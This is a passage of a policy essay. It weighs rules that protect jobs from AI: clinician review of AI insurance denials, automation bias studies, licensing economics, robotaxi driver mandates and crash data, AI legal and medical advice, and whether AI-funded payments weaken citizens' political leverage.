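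California already allowed only licensed health professionals to deny care as medically unnecessary (California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, 2024). In 2024 the California Medical Association, which represents doctors, sponsored a bill to apply the principle to AI. It became law as the Physicians Make Decisions Act, although the reviewer need not be a physician. According to the California Department of Insurance's *Use of Artificial Intelligence, Algorithms and Other Software Tools in Utilization Management* (2025), software may not deny, delay or modify care on grounds of medical necessity, and only a licensed professional competent in the clinical issues may judge whether care is necessary. The software must take account of the patient's own records instead of relying solely on group data, and regulators can inspect it.

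Regulators can also fine insurers that break these rules, and a wilful violation of the state's main law on health plans is a crime, according to the California Legislature's *SB-1120 Health care coverage* (2024).

Three associations of insurers opposed the bill unless legislators removed the requirement for a clinician's decision, which they called unnecessary and costly. They said insurers did not let such tools decide alone. Doctors gain from the law mainly because it limits how insurers can reject the treatments they order. Patients want those treatments too, so the profession's interest is closer to its clients' here than in therapy, where the law also keeps out a competitor. People who pay for insurance may bear some of the cost. The committee's analysis cites the Kaiser Family Foundation, a health research organisation, as saying that insurers use advance approval to hold down premiums.

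Later laws differ in how much review they require. Nebraska bars insurers from using AI output as the sole basis for finding care unnecessary, according to the Kansas Legislative Research Department's *Briefing Book 2026* (2026). Arizona requires a doctor to review each case individually and use independent medical judgement, Fox News reports. A doctor who glanced at each file for a second might satisfy Nebraska's wording but would violate Arizona's, though regulators would have to prove it. Seven more states passed laws in 2026, bringing the total to more than a dozen, according to RISE Health's *AI health insurance laws* (2026). The Illinois law, one of the seven, does not take effect until 2028.

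### Ben Green's critique

These laws protect patients only if the person really decides, and the policy researcher Ben Green doubts that most people assigned to decide do so. In *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (2021), he examined 41 laws, guidelines and other documents. Twenty restricted decisions that a machine makes alone, 14 emphasised that officials could use their own discretion, and seven called for "meaningful" human involvement without defining it precisely.

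An agency can avoid a restriction on fully automated decisions by adding a person who approves every decision. Green argues that giving officials discretion doesn't solve the problem, because people are bad at telling good algorithmic advice from bad. Police in London judged matches from a facial recognition system to be correct about three times as often as they were. American judges often override the advice of software that predicts whether a defendant will reoffend, but many do so to detain people who would be released under that advice.

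Green also argues that these policies make bad systems easier to adopt. In 2016, the Wisconsin Supreme Court let judges consult risk scores when sentencing offenders, provided the scores did not determine the sentence. Green points out that a score is useful only if it changes some sentences, and a score that does so needs a better safeguard than the judge's discretion.

The person overseeing an AI system may also take the blame for its errors. After Detroit police arrested a man because of a false facial recognition match, the police chief and the technology companies blamed the investigators. The chief had admitted that the system was wrong about 96% of the time. Clients who want someone to hold liable may find that a junior employee is liable and the managers who chose the system are not.

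Green's evidence doesn't all point the same way. Child welfare staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, managed to override many of their algorithm's errors.

### Experiments on automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's advice without enough independent scrutiny. In *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026) tested for it in 30 doctors and 18 final-year medical students. Each participant classified 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal with advice from an AI system, after learning that it had been 96% accurate in validation. During the study, the system was right about nine of the first ten recordings, six of the second ten, five of the third ten and none of the last ten.

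Participants' accuracy fell from 81% in the first block to 58% in the last. Only six of the 48 reported unprompted that the system had become less reliable. Half of the 48 had to give their own answer before they saw the AI's, a method meant to keep people thinking for themselves. Their initial answers stayed about as accurate throughout, but many then changed right answers to wrong ones. They scored 52% in the last block, compared with 65% for those who saw the advice first. As the advice got worse, participants lost confidence in themselves sooner than they lost trust in the AI. The last block's results are harder to interpret because the sound and the picture came from different recordings.

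Training doesn't remove the problem either. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a 2025 trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of training on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. They diagnosed six written cases and could consult suggestions from ChatGPT. For half of the doctors, researchers had put errors into three of the six suggestions. These doctors scored 73% on average, compared with 85% for the others. About 70% of participants chose to consult ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician.

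Doctors also make some of the same mistakes unaided. In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, a randomised study, the AI suggested a wrong diagnosis in 51 of 140 consultations, and doctors who saw the suggestion gave the same wrong diagnosis in 29 of those 51 (57%). When doctors could not see the AI's answer, they still matched its errors in 19 of 47 cases (40%). The difference was not statistically significant. A study that counted only how often doctors agreed with wrong advice would therefore exaggerate the harm the advice did.

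Experience gives professionals some protection against wrong advice. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an earlier experiment with 27 radiologists, in which wrong advice reduced correct ratings of mammograms from 80% to 20% among inexperienced radiologists, and from 82% to 46% among very experienced ones. But experts can also be too confident. In *Artificial Intelligence‐assisted Endoscopy and Examiner Confidence*, examiners looking for a disease of the gullet rejected correct AI advice and reached a wrong diagnosis in 16% of cases. Experts were more likely than others to abandon a correct first answer even though the AI agreed with it.

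Judges override software quite often. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on courts, cites one study in which judges followed a risk tool's recommendations 70% of the time and another in which some judges did better than the algorithm. The 30% override rate in the first study shows that judges don't approve every recommendation, but not whether their overrides corrected errors or introduced them.

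Suppose that an AI system makes 1,000 decisions and gets 100 wrong. A reviewer who corrects 40% of the errors but also overturns 5% of the right decisions removes 40 errors and adds 45. If the system had got 300 wrong, the same reviewer would remove 120 errors and add 35. In general, review reduces errors only if

ec > (1 − e)f,

where e is the share of the AI's decisions that are wrong, c is the share of those that the reviewer corrects, and f is the share of right decisions that the reviewer spoils. The heart-sound experiment fits this pattern. Participants did worse than the AI when it was 90% accurate and better than the AI when it was 60% or 50% accurate.

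As AI systems improve, accuracy becomes a weaker reason to require a human reviewer, and the case for one rests more on liability and the reviewer's ability to refuse. A rule that covers only denials, like Arizona's, also limits the harm a reviewer can do. A doctor who wrongly overrules the software under such a rule approves unnecessary care, which costs the insurer money but doesn't leave a patient without treatment.

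### A reviewer who decides and a reviewer who signs

Imagine two doctors who review denials for insurers. One has 15 minutes for each case, sees the whole medical record and can approve the treatment alone. The other sees only a recommendation with a one-line explanation, has a target of 60 cases an hour and needs a supervisor's permission to disagree. Both could satisfy a law that requires a doctor's approval, but only the first has much influence over what happens to the patient.

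The experiments may even make reviewers like the second doctor look more reliable than they are. The participants had no reason to prefer a wrong answer, whereas an insurer saves money each time its reviewer agrees to a denial. Oversight also depends partly on which outputs reach reviewers, as *Beyond accuracy* (2026), a study of AI in public services, observes. If software forwards only the cases it marks as uncertain, nobody reviews its errors in the rest.

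Critics conclude that human-in-the-loop rules preserve jobs but not human influence. That fairly describes the second doctor's position, and several proposals aim to give people in such jobs the kind of influence the first doctor has.

A caseload limit would give reviewers more time to read each request. At 15 minutes a request, a million requests a year would take 250,000 hours, or about 140 full-time reviewers, compared with about nine at one minute a request. Insurers would have to pay for the extra reviewers, so they have a reason to resist a limit. But if reviewers won one to protect their own jobs, patients would also have their requests read more carefully.

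Better records would let an auditor tell whether staff were using judgement or acting out of habit. *Artificial Intelligence for Thyroid Nodule Diagnosis* recommends recording the clinician's first decision, the AI's result and the final decision, so that a hospital can count how often the AI turned a right answer into a wrong one. Some agencies already require staff to justify an override in writing and get a supervisor's approval, according to Green. This makes it easier to agree with the system than to override it. Requiring reasons for agreement too would remove that advantage, although staff in a hurry could paste in the same sentence every time. An employer could also test staff by slipping in cases with known errors, as airports test luggage screeners with images of fake weapons.

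Staff who disagree with an AI system need protection as well. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) argues that overriding a system should not harm an employee's career, even where the employer measures staff by how many cases they close. Without such protection, an insurer with 200 reviewing doctors could replace the few who overrode its software. A law could forbid this, as whistleblower laws forbid employers to punish staff who report crimes.

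It is uncertain how well these measures work. Asking people to judge first did not help in the heart-sound experiment, although Green cites earlier studies where it did. Schlicker and colleagues suggest that hospitals and developers share the task, because they can monitor thousands of results and notice a decline that one doctor would miss.

Even a reviewer with plenty of time and a secure job can influence only individual cases, after someone else has chosen the system. Green would therefore require government agencies to justify an algorithm in writing, with evidence that any human oversight works. They could use the algorithm only after the public had reviewed and approved the justification. Citizens would then have their own say in how the state uses AI, instead of depending on the professional who handles their case.

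## The view that protecting occupations from AI harms the public

Green's safeguards would make human oversight more effective, but also slower and more expensive. Many economists think rules about who may do a job already make the public pay too much. They argue that when a state reserves work for certain people, there are fewer sellers, so prices rise and some customers go without. They also argue that better methods spread more slowly, because the outsiders most likely to try them can't enter the trade. A rule that protects drivers or lawyers from AI could therefore impose a diffuse loss on the public its supporters want to defend.

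### How a licence raises incomes

Suppose that anybody in a town may give tax advice, and that plenty of people will do it for $40 an hour. Clients buy 100 hours a day at that price. The state then introduces a licence, and the people who hold one can supply only 70 hours. Clients compete for those hours until the price reaches $55. The advisers now collect

70 × $15 = $1,050

a day more than it would take to keep them in the job. Economists call this extra income a rent. Clients lose the $1,050, and they also lose about ½ × 30 × $15 = $225 from the 30 hours they no longer buy, which were worth more than $40 to them but less than $55.

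Getting a licence takes time and money, which reduces the rent. If training costs the equivalent of $10 for each hour an adviser later works, a newcomer keeps only $5 of the extra $15. States often exempt people already in the trade, so they keep the full $15. This helps explain why established workers tend to support licensing.

Now suppose software could give equally good advice for $5. If the licence kept the software out of the market, clients would pay $50 an hour more than they needed to, and the gap would grow as software got cheaper, without any change in the law.

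The example leaves out the main argument for licences, which is that clients often can't tell good advice from bad. A licence guarantees that the adviser has had some training, and clients may be glad to pay for that.

### What licensing costs in the United States

In *A Welfare Analysis of Occupational Licensing in U.S. States*, Kleiner and Soltas (2022) weighed these effects against each other. States license different occupations; a dental assistant, for example, needs a licence in Minnesota but not in Wisconsin. They used a national survey to measure the share of workers with a licence in each occupation and state, then compared wages, hours and employment, allowing for general differences between states and between occupations. Licensing all workers in an occupation, rather than none, raised wages by 15% and hours per worker by 3%, but cut employment by 29%.

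In Kleiner and Soltas's model, the fall in employment shows that licensing leaves workers worse off, because more people would join the occupation if the higher pay made up for the training. Changes in total spending on the occupation show whether customers are better or worse off. Kleiner and Soltas estimate that licensing destroys about 12% of the surplus, the total benefit that workers and customers get from dealing with each other. Workers bear about 70% of this loss and customers about 30%. Higher wages repaid workers only about 60% of what the training cost them, while customers valued the better training enough to offset 80% of the price rise.

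This only partly supports the economists' case. Licensing did more harm than good overall, but workers bore most of the loss, and customers got most of the value they paid for.

The estimate also applies only to occupations that some states license and others don't. Kleiner and Soltas say their main findings are uninformative about doctors and lawyers, whom every state licenses. Extrapolating to such occupations, they estimate that licensing raises what customers will pay by about 50%, enough to make licensing worthwhile.

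A ban on AI is probably worse for customers than an ordinary licence, because it requires no extra training, so they pay more without getting a more skilled worker. But Kleiner and Soltas assume that customers can judge what they are buying and that nobody else is affected. A driverless car's behaviour, for example, also affects pedestrians, who never chose to ride in it.

### European guilds

Before modern licensing, craftsmen and merchants in most European towns needed permission to practise their trade from a guild, an association with exclusive legal rights to that trade. Ogilvie, in *The Economics of Guilds* (2014), argues that guilds used these rights to earn rents, meaning profits above what competition would allow, and gave rulers a share in return for enforcing the rights. In her view, guilds mostly enriched their members at everyone else's expense, though some of their activities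 may have helped the public.

The court records she cites show that the rules hurt both working women and consumers. In 1669 a town court fined a weaver a maidservant's yearly wage for letting a female servant weave. In 1662 a Bohemian court fined three villagers for buying cheap clothes from tailors outside the guild. Few people could become guild masters. Masters made up at most 5% of the inhabitants of Paris or Florence, and the Parisian grocers charged a trained worker about nine years' wages to become one.

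Guilds also resisted new machines. The multi-shuttle ribbon frame let producers in the Netherlands and Basel make ribbons cheaply, and most European governments kept those ribbons out to protect their own guilds.

Other historians reply that guilds survived for centuries because they trained apprentices and guaranteed quality, and that black markets limited the damage they did. Ogilvie answers that people would not have paid so much to enter guilds or get round them if guild privileges had been worthless. She also points out that guilds weakened early in England and the Low Countries, where towns without powerful guilds, such as Manchester and Birmingham, grew fast. This suggests that guilds held back growth, but those countries differed from the rest of Europe in many other ways.

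The guild evidence is useful for judging protection from AI because it covers centuries, long enough to see what protected groups do with their position. It is a poor guide to how much such protection would harm the public today, because guilds excluded women, Jews and migrants from whole trades, while a modern rule against AI excludes a product and can be repealed by voters.

### Robotaxis and the required human operator

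In American cities the argument is now about robotaxis, which carry passengers without a driver. Rogelberg (2026) reports that Waymo, the Google sister company that dominates the business, has about 4,000 of them, up from 700 in early 2025. Minneapolis is considering requiring a human monitor for autonomous vehicles (Rogelberg, 2026). Several unions want the law to keep a person in the car, and the president of the Teamsters, which represents truck drivers, has called for a federal rule, according to Axios' *Unions bash AI as opposition grows*.

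A proposed Minneapolis ordinance would have required every robotaxi to carry a licensed driver, paid at least the minimum wage and seated within reach of the steering, brakes and accelerator. Supporters said it would protect thousands of rideshare jobs. The city council passed it, but Mayor Jacob Frey vetoed it and called it a back-door ban. On 15 October 2026 seven council members voted to override the veto, two short of the nine needed, according to MPR News' *Minneapolis City Council fails to override mayoral veto of autonomous rideshare rules* (2026). Supporters say they will try again.

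Frey's description was fair. Paying someone $16 an hour to monitor a car for 16 hours a day would cost about $93,000 a year, and a company that has to pay for a driver anyway has little reason to buy a robotaxi.

A similar bill in Massachusetts, backed by the Teamsters, was in committee in 2025, according to *Labor unions mobilize to challenge advance of algorithms in workplaces* in The Philadelphia Inquirer. Drivers there got much of what they wanted without the bill. In spring 2026 the governor's office dropped a provision that would have let robotaxis operate, after objections from labour leaders including the App Drivers Union, which represents over 70,000 drivers (Wilkins 2026, *Thousands of Angry Drivers Forced Massachusetts to Abandon Permit for Driverless Cars*, citing the *Boston Globe*). New York's governor withdrew a proposal to allow robotaxis beyond New York City in February.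 In Illinois, a bill for a pilot programme was stuck in a House committee in mid-November (Shepherd 2026, *Waymo cars map Chicago while AV bill stalls*).

In August the Teamsters also sued several California agencies over the state's rules for self-driving trucks, according to *Teamsters sue California over self-driving truck rules* (DiFeliciantonio, 2026). So far, unions have been better at keeping driverless vehicles out of a state than at getting a person on board, though the result for passengers is much the same.

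### What a year's delay would cost

The best safety comparison from outside Waymo comes from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American research body funded by insurers. Robotaxi companies report even tiny scrapes, while human drivers often report nothing. To make the two comparable, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026), in *Rise of the machines*, read the description of each robotaxi crash and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported it to the police. Over about 50 million miles between 2021 and 2024, Waymo's driverless cars had 68% fewer police-reportable crashes per mile than human drivers in the same areas, and 81% fewer crashes with injuries.

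The injury figure is based on only 14 Waymo crashes, so the true reduction could plausibly be anywhere from 68% to 89%. Nearly half of the Waymo cars in the sample's crashes were empty, so there were fewer people to hurt. The human average includes drunk and distracted drivers. Nobody died in a robotaxi crash in the period, but human drivers would have had only about one fatal crash over the same distance, so the lack of deaths is weak evidence that robotaxis are safer. The mileage figures come from Waymo, because no other company publishes them.

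Waymo's own analysis covers 271 million miles up to June 2026 and shows 82% fewer injury crashes and 95% fewer crashes with serious injury or death than with human drivers. The company has an obvious interest in the result, although it publishes the crash reports it used so others can check them. The two analyses give nearly the same percentages but different estimates of how dangerous human drivers are. Waymo raises the human injury rate to allow for unreported crashes and for the riskier streets where its cars drive.

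That difference matters when estimating what a delay costs. Suppose a city kept out 1,000 robotaxis for a year, and each would have driven 50,000 miles in place of a human driver:

| Type of crash | Human drivers, per million miles | Waymo, per million miles | Extra crashes from a year's delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any injury (Teoh and colleagues) | 1.49 | 0.28 | About 60 |
| Any injury (Waymo) | 3.77 | 0.67 | About 155 |
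| Serious injury or death (Waymo) | 0.21 | 0.01 | About 10 |

If half of the robotaxis' trips replaced bus rides, walking or staying at home, the delay would cause only about 23 to 61 extra injury crashes. On either set of figures, robotaxis would cause fewer injury crashes than the drivers they replaced unless they drove more than five times as far, though heavier traffic could also lead other people to crash.

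The service workers' union SEIU estimates that each robotaxi replaces about four jobs, according to Shepherd, so the delay would save 4,000 jobs. The estimate probably includes many part-time drivers. If a full-time driver covers 30,000 to 40,000 miles a year, 50 million miles would keep about 1,250 to 1,700 people in work. The delay would preserve those jobs for a year, but the city would have roughly ten more serious crashes.

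Drivers know when robotaxis threaten their jobs, but nobody can say which crashes a robotaxi would have avoided. The people hurt in those crashes are therefore as hard to organise as the young people whom no firm hires.

The crash data may not reflect how safe the cars are in northern cities, because they come from Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and, in Waymo's analysis, Atlanta, which have little snow. In Chicago, people still drive Waymo's cars while the company prepares them for winter. Minneapolis therefore had a good reason to want a monitor at first, to test the cars, but the need would end once they had shown they could cope with winter.

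### Medical and legal advice for people without a professional

Passengers who can't take a robotaxi can usually find another ride, but many people with a legal problem have no lawyer. The Legal Services Corporation, which funds legal aid in the United States, estimated in *The Justice Gap* (2022) that low-income Americans get no help, or not enough, with 92% of their serious civil legal problems. If they can't use a chatbot, they will often miss the deadline for answering a lawsuit.

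Licensing rules already make free legal help harder to provide. Upsolve, an American non-profit, wanted to train non-lawyers such as clergy to explain how to answer a debt collector's lawsuit on a simple court form. New York treats this as practising law without a licence. A judge stopped the state from enforcing its ban against the scheme in 2022, but an appeals court threw out that order in 2025 and sent the case back.

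AI legal advice is already good by some measures. In October 2025 the testing company Vals AI compared lawyers with four AI products on 200 legal research questions. The lawyers scored 69% and the AI products scored between 74% and 78%. But the questions were well written, whereas a tenant facing eviction may not know which facts to include. Courts have also found invented cases in hundreds of filings, many from people who had relied on AI without a lawyer to check it.

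In medicine, too, there is a gap between the information an AI system can provide and what people get from it. Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, gave 1,298 British adults descriptions of medical problems and asked what the condition might be and where to seek help. The AI models identified a relevant condition in about 95% of cases when researchers gave them the full description. People using the same models did so in less than 35% of cases, no better than people who used a search engine or any other method they chose. Users often left out important symptoms or missed the right answer among several suggestions. The models dated from 2024, and newer ones have more medical knowledge, but that will help users only if the models also ask better questions.

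Results have been more encouraging when a health worker, rather than the patient, uses the AI. In a 2025 study of nearly 40,000 visits to clinics in Nairobi, staff who had an AI system checking their decisions made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors than colleagues without it. OpenAI carried out the study with Penda Health, which runs the clinics, so both had an interest in the outcome. Many of the staff were clinical officers, who have less training than doctors. A rule that let such staff do more with AI might bring care to patients who will never see a doctor, while still leaving a person responsible.

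New York legislators introduced a bill in 2025, S7263, that would make chatbot owners liable for harm from answers that would count as unlicensed practice if a person gave them. It covered law and medicine, among other professions, and owners could not escape liability by warning users that they were talking to a machine. A company can't easily tell which users could afford a professional, so it would probably refuse everyone. Poorer users would then lose the only advice they had, while wealthier ones would call a lawyer.

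Legislators can target bad advice more narrowly. In 2024 the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, acted against DoNotPay, which had sold a "robot lawyer" without testing whether it worked as well as a human lawyer. The company agreed to pay $193,000 and to stop making that comparison without evidence. The settlement protected customers from a false promise without forbidding anyone to offer legal help.

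### Leverage that a price estimate leaves out

Supporters of occupational rules can reply that these calculations leave out political influence. Kleiner and Soltas count wages, prices and the cost of training. Their 12% figure excludes any benefit from keeping a government dependent on people who can refuse to cooperate. Suppose a rule costs each of a million residents $30 a year and saves 4,000 jobs. Judged only as a way to save jobs, it costs $7,500 per job a year and may be poor value. But many residents might be willing to pay $30 a year if the rule also gave them a reliable way to resist an abusive government.

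The reply works only if people in the protected jobs can use their position to help others. Drivers sometimes can. In May 2020, Minneapolis bus drivers refused to carry arrested protesters for the police, and their union backed them. If the buses had been driverless, no driver could have refused. A robotaxi monitor could also stop the car, but would be working alone, on low pay, for the company that owned it. The Minneapolis ordinance aimed to give monitors control of the vehicle, which is much less than a right to refuse an order and keep the job.

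People with influence can also use it only for themselves. From 1282 Florence's guilds supplied the members of its governing council, so guild members had about as much political power as any workers in Europe. But they were a small minority of the city's people, and Ogilvie's evidence suggests that guilds generally used their power to keep others out. The Massachusetts drivers' union helped to change a governor's mind, but the change protected its members' work and gave other residents no new say over AI.

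Professionals whose ordinary work is to act for someone else have a stronger claim to protection. A doctor who can overturn an insurer's denial uses that power for a patient every time, provided the doctor actually reviews the case. The experiments on automation bias give reason to doubt that this happens.

A government can also protect workers' influence without reserving a task for them. In Washington, DC, a revised bill from November 2026 would allow robotaxis and give rideshare drivers the right to bargain collectively, which independent contractors generally lack under federal law. Rogers (2026) writes in *DC Bill Ties Robotaxis to Rideshare Drivers’ Right to Organize* that no other city has tried this combination. The drivers would gain a new form of explicit influence, and passengers could still choose a driverless car. But drivers would lose bargaining power as robotaxis took over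 more rides, because a strike would halt a smaller share of the service.

### Temporary and permanent rules

Temporary protection has a better economic case than permanent protection. A 55-year-old driver can't become an electrician in a month, and if thousands of drivers lose their work at once, they will compete for the same jobs. A two-year delay would let some retire and others retrain, and would warn young people not to enter the trade. In the robotaxi example, it would also mean about 20 more serious crashes. A permanent rule would add about ten every year, even long after the original drivers have retired, and more if the cars keep improving.

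But delay helps workers only if something is done for them in the meantime. The DC bill would charge robotaxi companies 7.5 cents a mile and, for the first three years, spend a quarter of the revenue on retraining drivers. If companies ran the maximum of 800 cars and each car drove 50,000 miles a year, the fee would raise $3 million annually. Retraining would receive $2.25 million over the three years, before administrative costs. If SEIU is right that each car replaces four jobs, that is about $700 per displaced driver, which would not pay for much training.

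Temporary rules also tend to last, because the group they protect campaigns for renewal and the public that pays for them seldom objects. Legislators can make a rule harder to keep by setting an expiry date, so that its supporters have to win again. The revised DC bill, by contrast, makes the limit on robotaxi numbers harder to raise. An earlier version would have let the city's transport department raise it, but Rogers explains that this would now take a new law.

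Evidence is a better basis than a date for ending a safety rule. The DC bill would require companies to complete 75,000 miles of local driverless testing before they could apply to carry paying passengers. At the human crash rate Teoh and colleagues found, an average driver would have about 0.1 injury crashes in that distance, so a clean record would be almost no evidence of safety. Over 2 million miles, an average driver would have about three, with only about a 5% chance of having none. A hundred cars could cover that distance in five months. Minneapolis could have required monitors until a company had driven 2 million miles in winter, and counted each time a monitor had to take over.

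### A test for occupational rules

Four questions separate most of the good rules from the bad ones. What would the people affected get with the rule, and what would they get without it? Can the worker it protects use the job's power to help anyone else? Could a narrower rule achieve the same thing? What would end the rule? The table gives rough answers for four of the rules discussed so far.

| Rule | Effect on the people served | Can the worker act for others? | Narrower alternative | What ends it? |
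|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monitor in every robotaxi (Minneapolis) | More crashes if companies stay away | Barely | Monitors until the cars pass a winter test | Only repeal |
| Clinician's review of insurance denials (California) | Slower denials, possibly higher premiums | Yes, with enough time and independence | Review of a sample, with audits | Only repeal |
| Liability for AI legal and medical advice (New York bill) | Many would get no advice | Yes, but only for clients who can pay | Penalties for false claims and careless design | Only repeal |
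| Fleet limit and bargaining rights (DC bill) | Fewer robotaxis, but some | To some extent, through a union | Bargaining rights without the limit | A new law for the limit |

On the first question, the fair comparison for someone who can't afford a professional is between AI and no advice at all, rather than between AI and a good professional. A cautious answer also depends on how much harm bad advice could do, since a mistaken explanation of a court form may be easier to put right than a missed heart attack.

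If the worker can't act for anyone else, the rule mainly supports that worker's income, and legislators should ask whether cash payments would do so at less cost to the public. If the worker can act for others, the rule may be worth keeping even when it is expensive. Suppose robots could one day carry out evictions and arrests more cheaply than police officers and injure fewer people. A law that still required an officer would cost more and perhaps lead to more injuries, but it would keep in place people who can refuse an unlawful order, the safeguard that Kulveit and colleagues fear losing.

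## Paying people for their losses or restoring their influence

A police officer who can refuse an unlawful order may cost more than a machine, so a government could use the machine instead and divide the savings among its citizens. Supporters of this approach think that if AI makes a country rich, income support, shared ownership of companies or a public investment fund can repair most of the harm. Critics reply that people whose work nobody needs will depend on whoever pays them.

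### Money as a form of power

Money itself gives people some power. Someone with a secure income can turn down a bad job, hire a lawyer or give to a campaign, and firms make what people with money want to buy. Money can also help workers strike. If the government paid 10,000 strikers $1,000 a month each, they would together have about $2.3 million a week to live on that their union did not have to provide.

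Payments that go to everybody also reach people whom other remedies miss, such as the young people whom no firm hires.

People can sometimes have influence without working. Many of the landowners who controlled seats in the British Parliament before 1832 lived on rent. If income from property made them powerful, perhaps shares in AI companies could do the same for everyone.

But the landowners owned the source of their income, so no official decided each year whether to pay them. Even ownership did not protect them for ever. Kulveit and colleagues cite the researcher Beren Millidge's argument that owning capital is not enough to keep power when technology changes the economy fast, since England's landed aristocracy started in a strong position but still lost ground to industrial entrepreneurs.

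### The shifted burden

Kulveit and colleagues' main objection is to payments made through the state. When AI weakens people's hold on the economy, they ask the government to tax AI profits and share the proceeds. People then rely more on a state that relies less on them, because its money no longer comes from their work. Kulveit and colleagues call this a shifted burden because the task of protecting people has moved from the economy to the government.

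Suppose a country has 10 million adults, and its government collects $120 billion a year in taxes on their work. A month-long strike by all of them would cost the government $10 billion in those taxes alone. AI then takes over most jobs. Taxes on work fall to $20 billion, taxes on AI profits more than make up the difference, and the government pays every adult $15,000 a year. The same strike would now cost the government less than $2 billion, but withholding a month's payments would cost citizens $12.5 billion. Although citizens are better off than before, the government now has the leverage they used to have.

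An elected government that withheld the payments would probably lose the next election. The argument therefore depends on whether elections would still bind a government that could manage without its voters' work. No such government exists, but some come close in terms of revenue because they are funded mainly by oil.

### What oil states show

Kuwait's government gets most of its revenue from oil and does not tax its citizens' wages. In early 2011, as protests spread through the Arab world, the emir gave each citizen 1,000 dinars, about $3,500, and more than a year of free basic food. In May 2024 a later emir suspended the elected parliament for up to four years. Kuwaitis kept their public-sector jobs and subsidies, but lost an assembly that had often obstructed the ruling family's ministers.

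*Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (Irwin, Wu and Barez, 2026) also treats oil states as a warning, but it says that most citizens of Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty, which is wrong about Saudi Arabia and Oman. Many people there live comfortably under rulers they cannot vote out, so those two countries better illustrate what critics of payment fear.

Ross (2015), reviewing the research on oil and democracy, found robust evidence that petroleum makes authoritarian regimes last longer. However, countries with oil may have been undemocratic for other reasons. Haber and Menaldo (2011), in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?*, therefore followed each country over time, using data that go back to 1800. They found that countries did not become less democratic as they came to depend more on oil and minerals.

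Andersen and Ross (2012), in *The Big Oil Change*, re-examined the same data. They accept that Haber and Menaldo may be right about the period before the 1970s, but find that oil has clearly hindered transitions to democracy since about 1980. They argue that foreign companies took much of the oil income until governments in developing countries captured it in the 1970s. Prichard, Salardi and Segal (2018), in *Taxation, non-tax revenue and democracy*, reach a compatible result with better data on public finances. They find that the political harm follows changes in government revenue more closely than the country's income from resources.

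This is fairly good evidence that money matters politically when it goes straight to the government, but weaker evidence that taxation itself produces representation, because oil money also pays for police and for favours to powerful families. Most of the evidence also concerns dictatorships that survived rather than democracies that failed.

An oil state still needs people as soldiers and clerks, but AI might do those jobs too. Oil also stays in the ground, where the government can tax it, whereas an AI company can move its profits abroad. A government that relied on taxing those profits might have to please the company before anyone else.

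### Norway and Alaska

Norway grew rich on oil and stayed democratic. *Is Russia Cursed by Oil?* groups it with Canada and Denmark as a stable liberal democracy. All Norwegian men and women had the vote by 1913, more than fifty years before anyone found oil there. The government saves its oil income in a fund that was worth about $2 trillion at the end of 2025, and its budget rule limits withdrawals to an average of about 3% of the fund a year. These withdrawals pay for roughly a quarter of public spending and taxes pay for most of the rest, so the government still needs Norwegians to work. Norway's record supports the view that strong institutions can survive a windfall, but it can't show how they would fare if people's work no longer mattered.

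A public fund also gives its owners a financial interest in the success of the companies it invests in. In November 2025 Norway's parliament paused the ethical exclusions of its sovereign wealth fund while the government reviewed them. The finance minister had warned that the rules could force the fund to sell its shares in large American technology companies.

Route Fifty's *When You Give Alaskans a Universal Basic Income, They Still Keep Working* (2018) explains that Alaska set up an oil fund in 1976 and has sent every resident a yearly dividend since 1982. In the years before the article appeared, the dividend was as much as $2,072. Alaska abolished its income tax in 1980, so the state now pays its residents without taxing their income.

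Alaskans strongly defend the annual dividend they receive from the Alaska Permanent Fund. In a 1999 advisory vote, 83% of voters opposed spending some of the fund's earnings on public services. But in 2016 Governor Bill Walker vetoed about half of that year's dividend to help close a budget gap, and the state's supreme court upheld the veto. The state constitution protects the fund's capital but doesn't guarantee the dividend.

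Mike Dunleavy won the next election after promising a larger dividend. According to the Watson Institute's *What if we just give people money?*, he turned the race into a vote on whether people wanted a bigger cheque. The budget that followed took $130 million from Medicaid, which pays for poorer people's health care, and $70 million from the University of Alaska, and it cut the ferry system by 31%. Alaskans have influence over their dividend, but the fight over it left less room for other priorities.

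*The Labor Market Impacts of Universal and Permanent Cash Transfers* found that Alaska's dividend had no effect on overall employment, although it raised part-time work by 1.8 percentage points. So Alaska is another place where people receive money and are still needed. Alaskans also overwhelmingly favour oil and gas development, and many of them work in the industry as well as receiving the dividend. Citizens who lived on an AI dividend might be just as reluctant to restrict AI, even where it was reducing their influence.

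### Whether payments change how people vote

In a randomised American trial, a non-profit gave 1,000 people on low incomes $1,000 a month for three years, tax-free, and gave a control group of 2,000 people $50 a month. Broockman, Rhodes and colleagues (2024), in *The Causal Effects of Income on Political Attitudes and Behavior*, used the trial to test whether money gives people more of a political voice. Recipients did not vote more than the control group. Americans with higher incomes do vote more, but the estimates were precise enough to rule out an effect as large as that relationship would predict. Trust in government, support for democracy and most policy preferences did not change either.

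Recipients did feel slightly warmer towards their state's governor, who had nothing to do with the money. OpenResearch's *Key Findings* suggests that people in a better mood may have thought better of whoever was in office. There was also some evidence that recipients came to see work as more important, although *The Employment Effects of a Guaranteed Income* (Vivalt, Rhodes and colleagues, 2024) found that their labour market participation fell by 4.1 percentage points and their income apart from the payments fell by about $1,800 a year.

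The trial counts against the idea that extra money automatically brings more political involvement. It also gives no sign that payments make people passive. But a charity made the payments, the recipients lived among neighbours who got nothing, and everyone knew the money would stop after three years, so the trial cannot show what happens when a whole population depends on its government.

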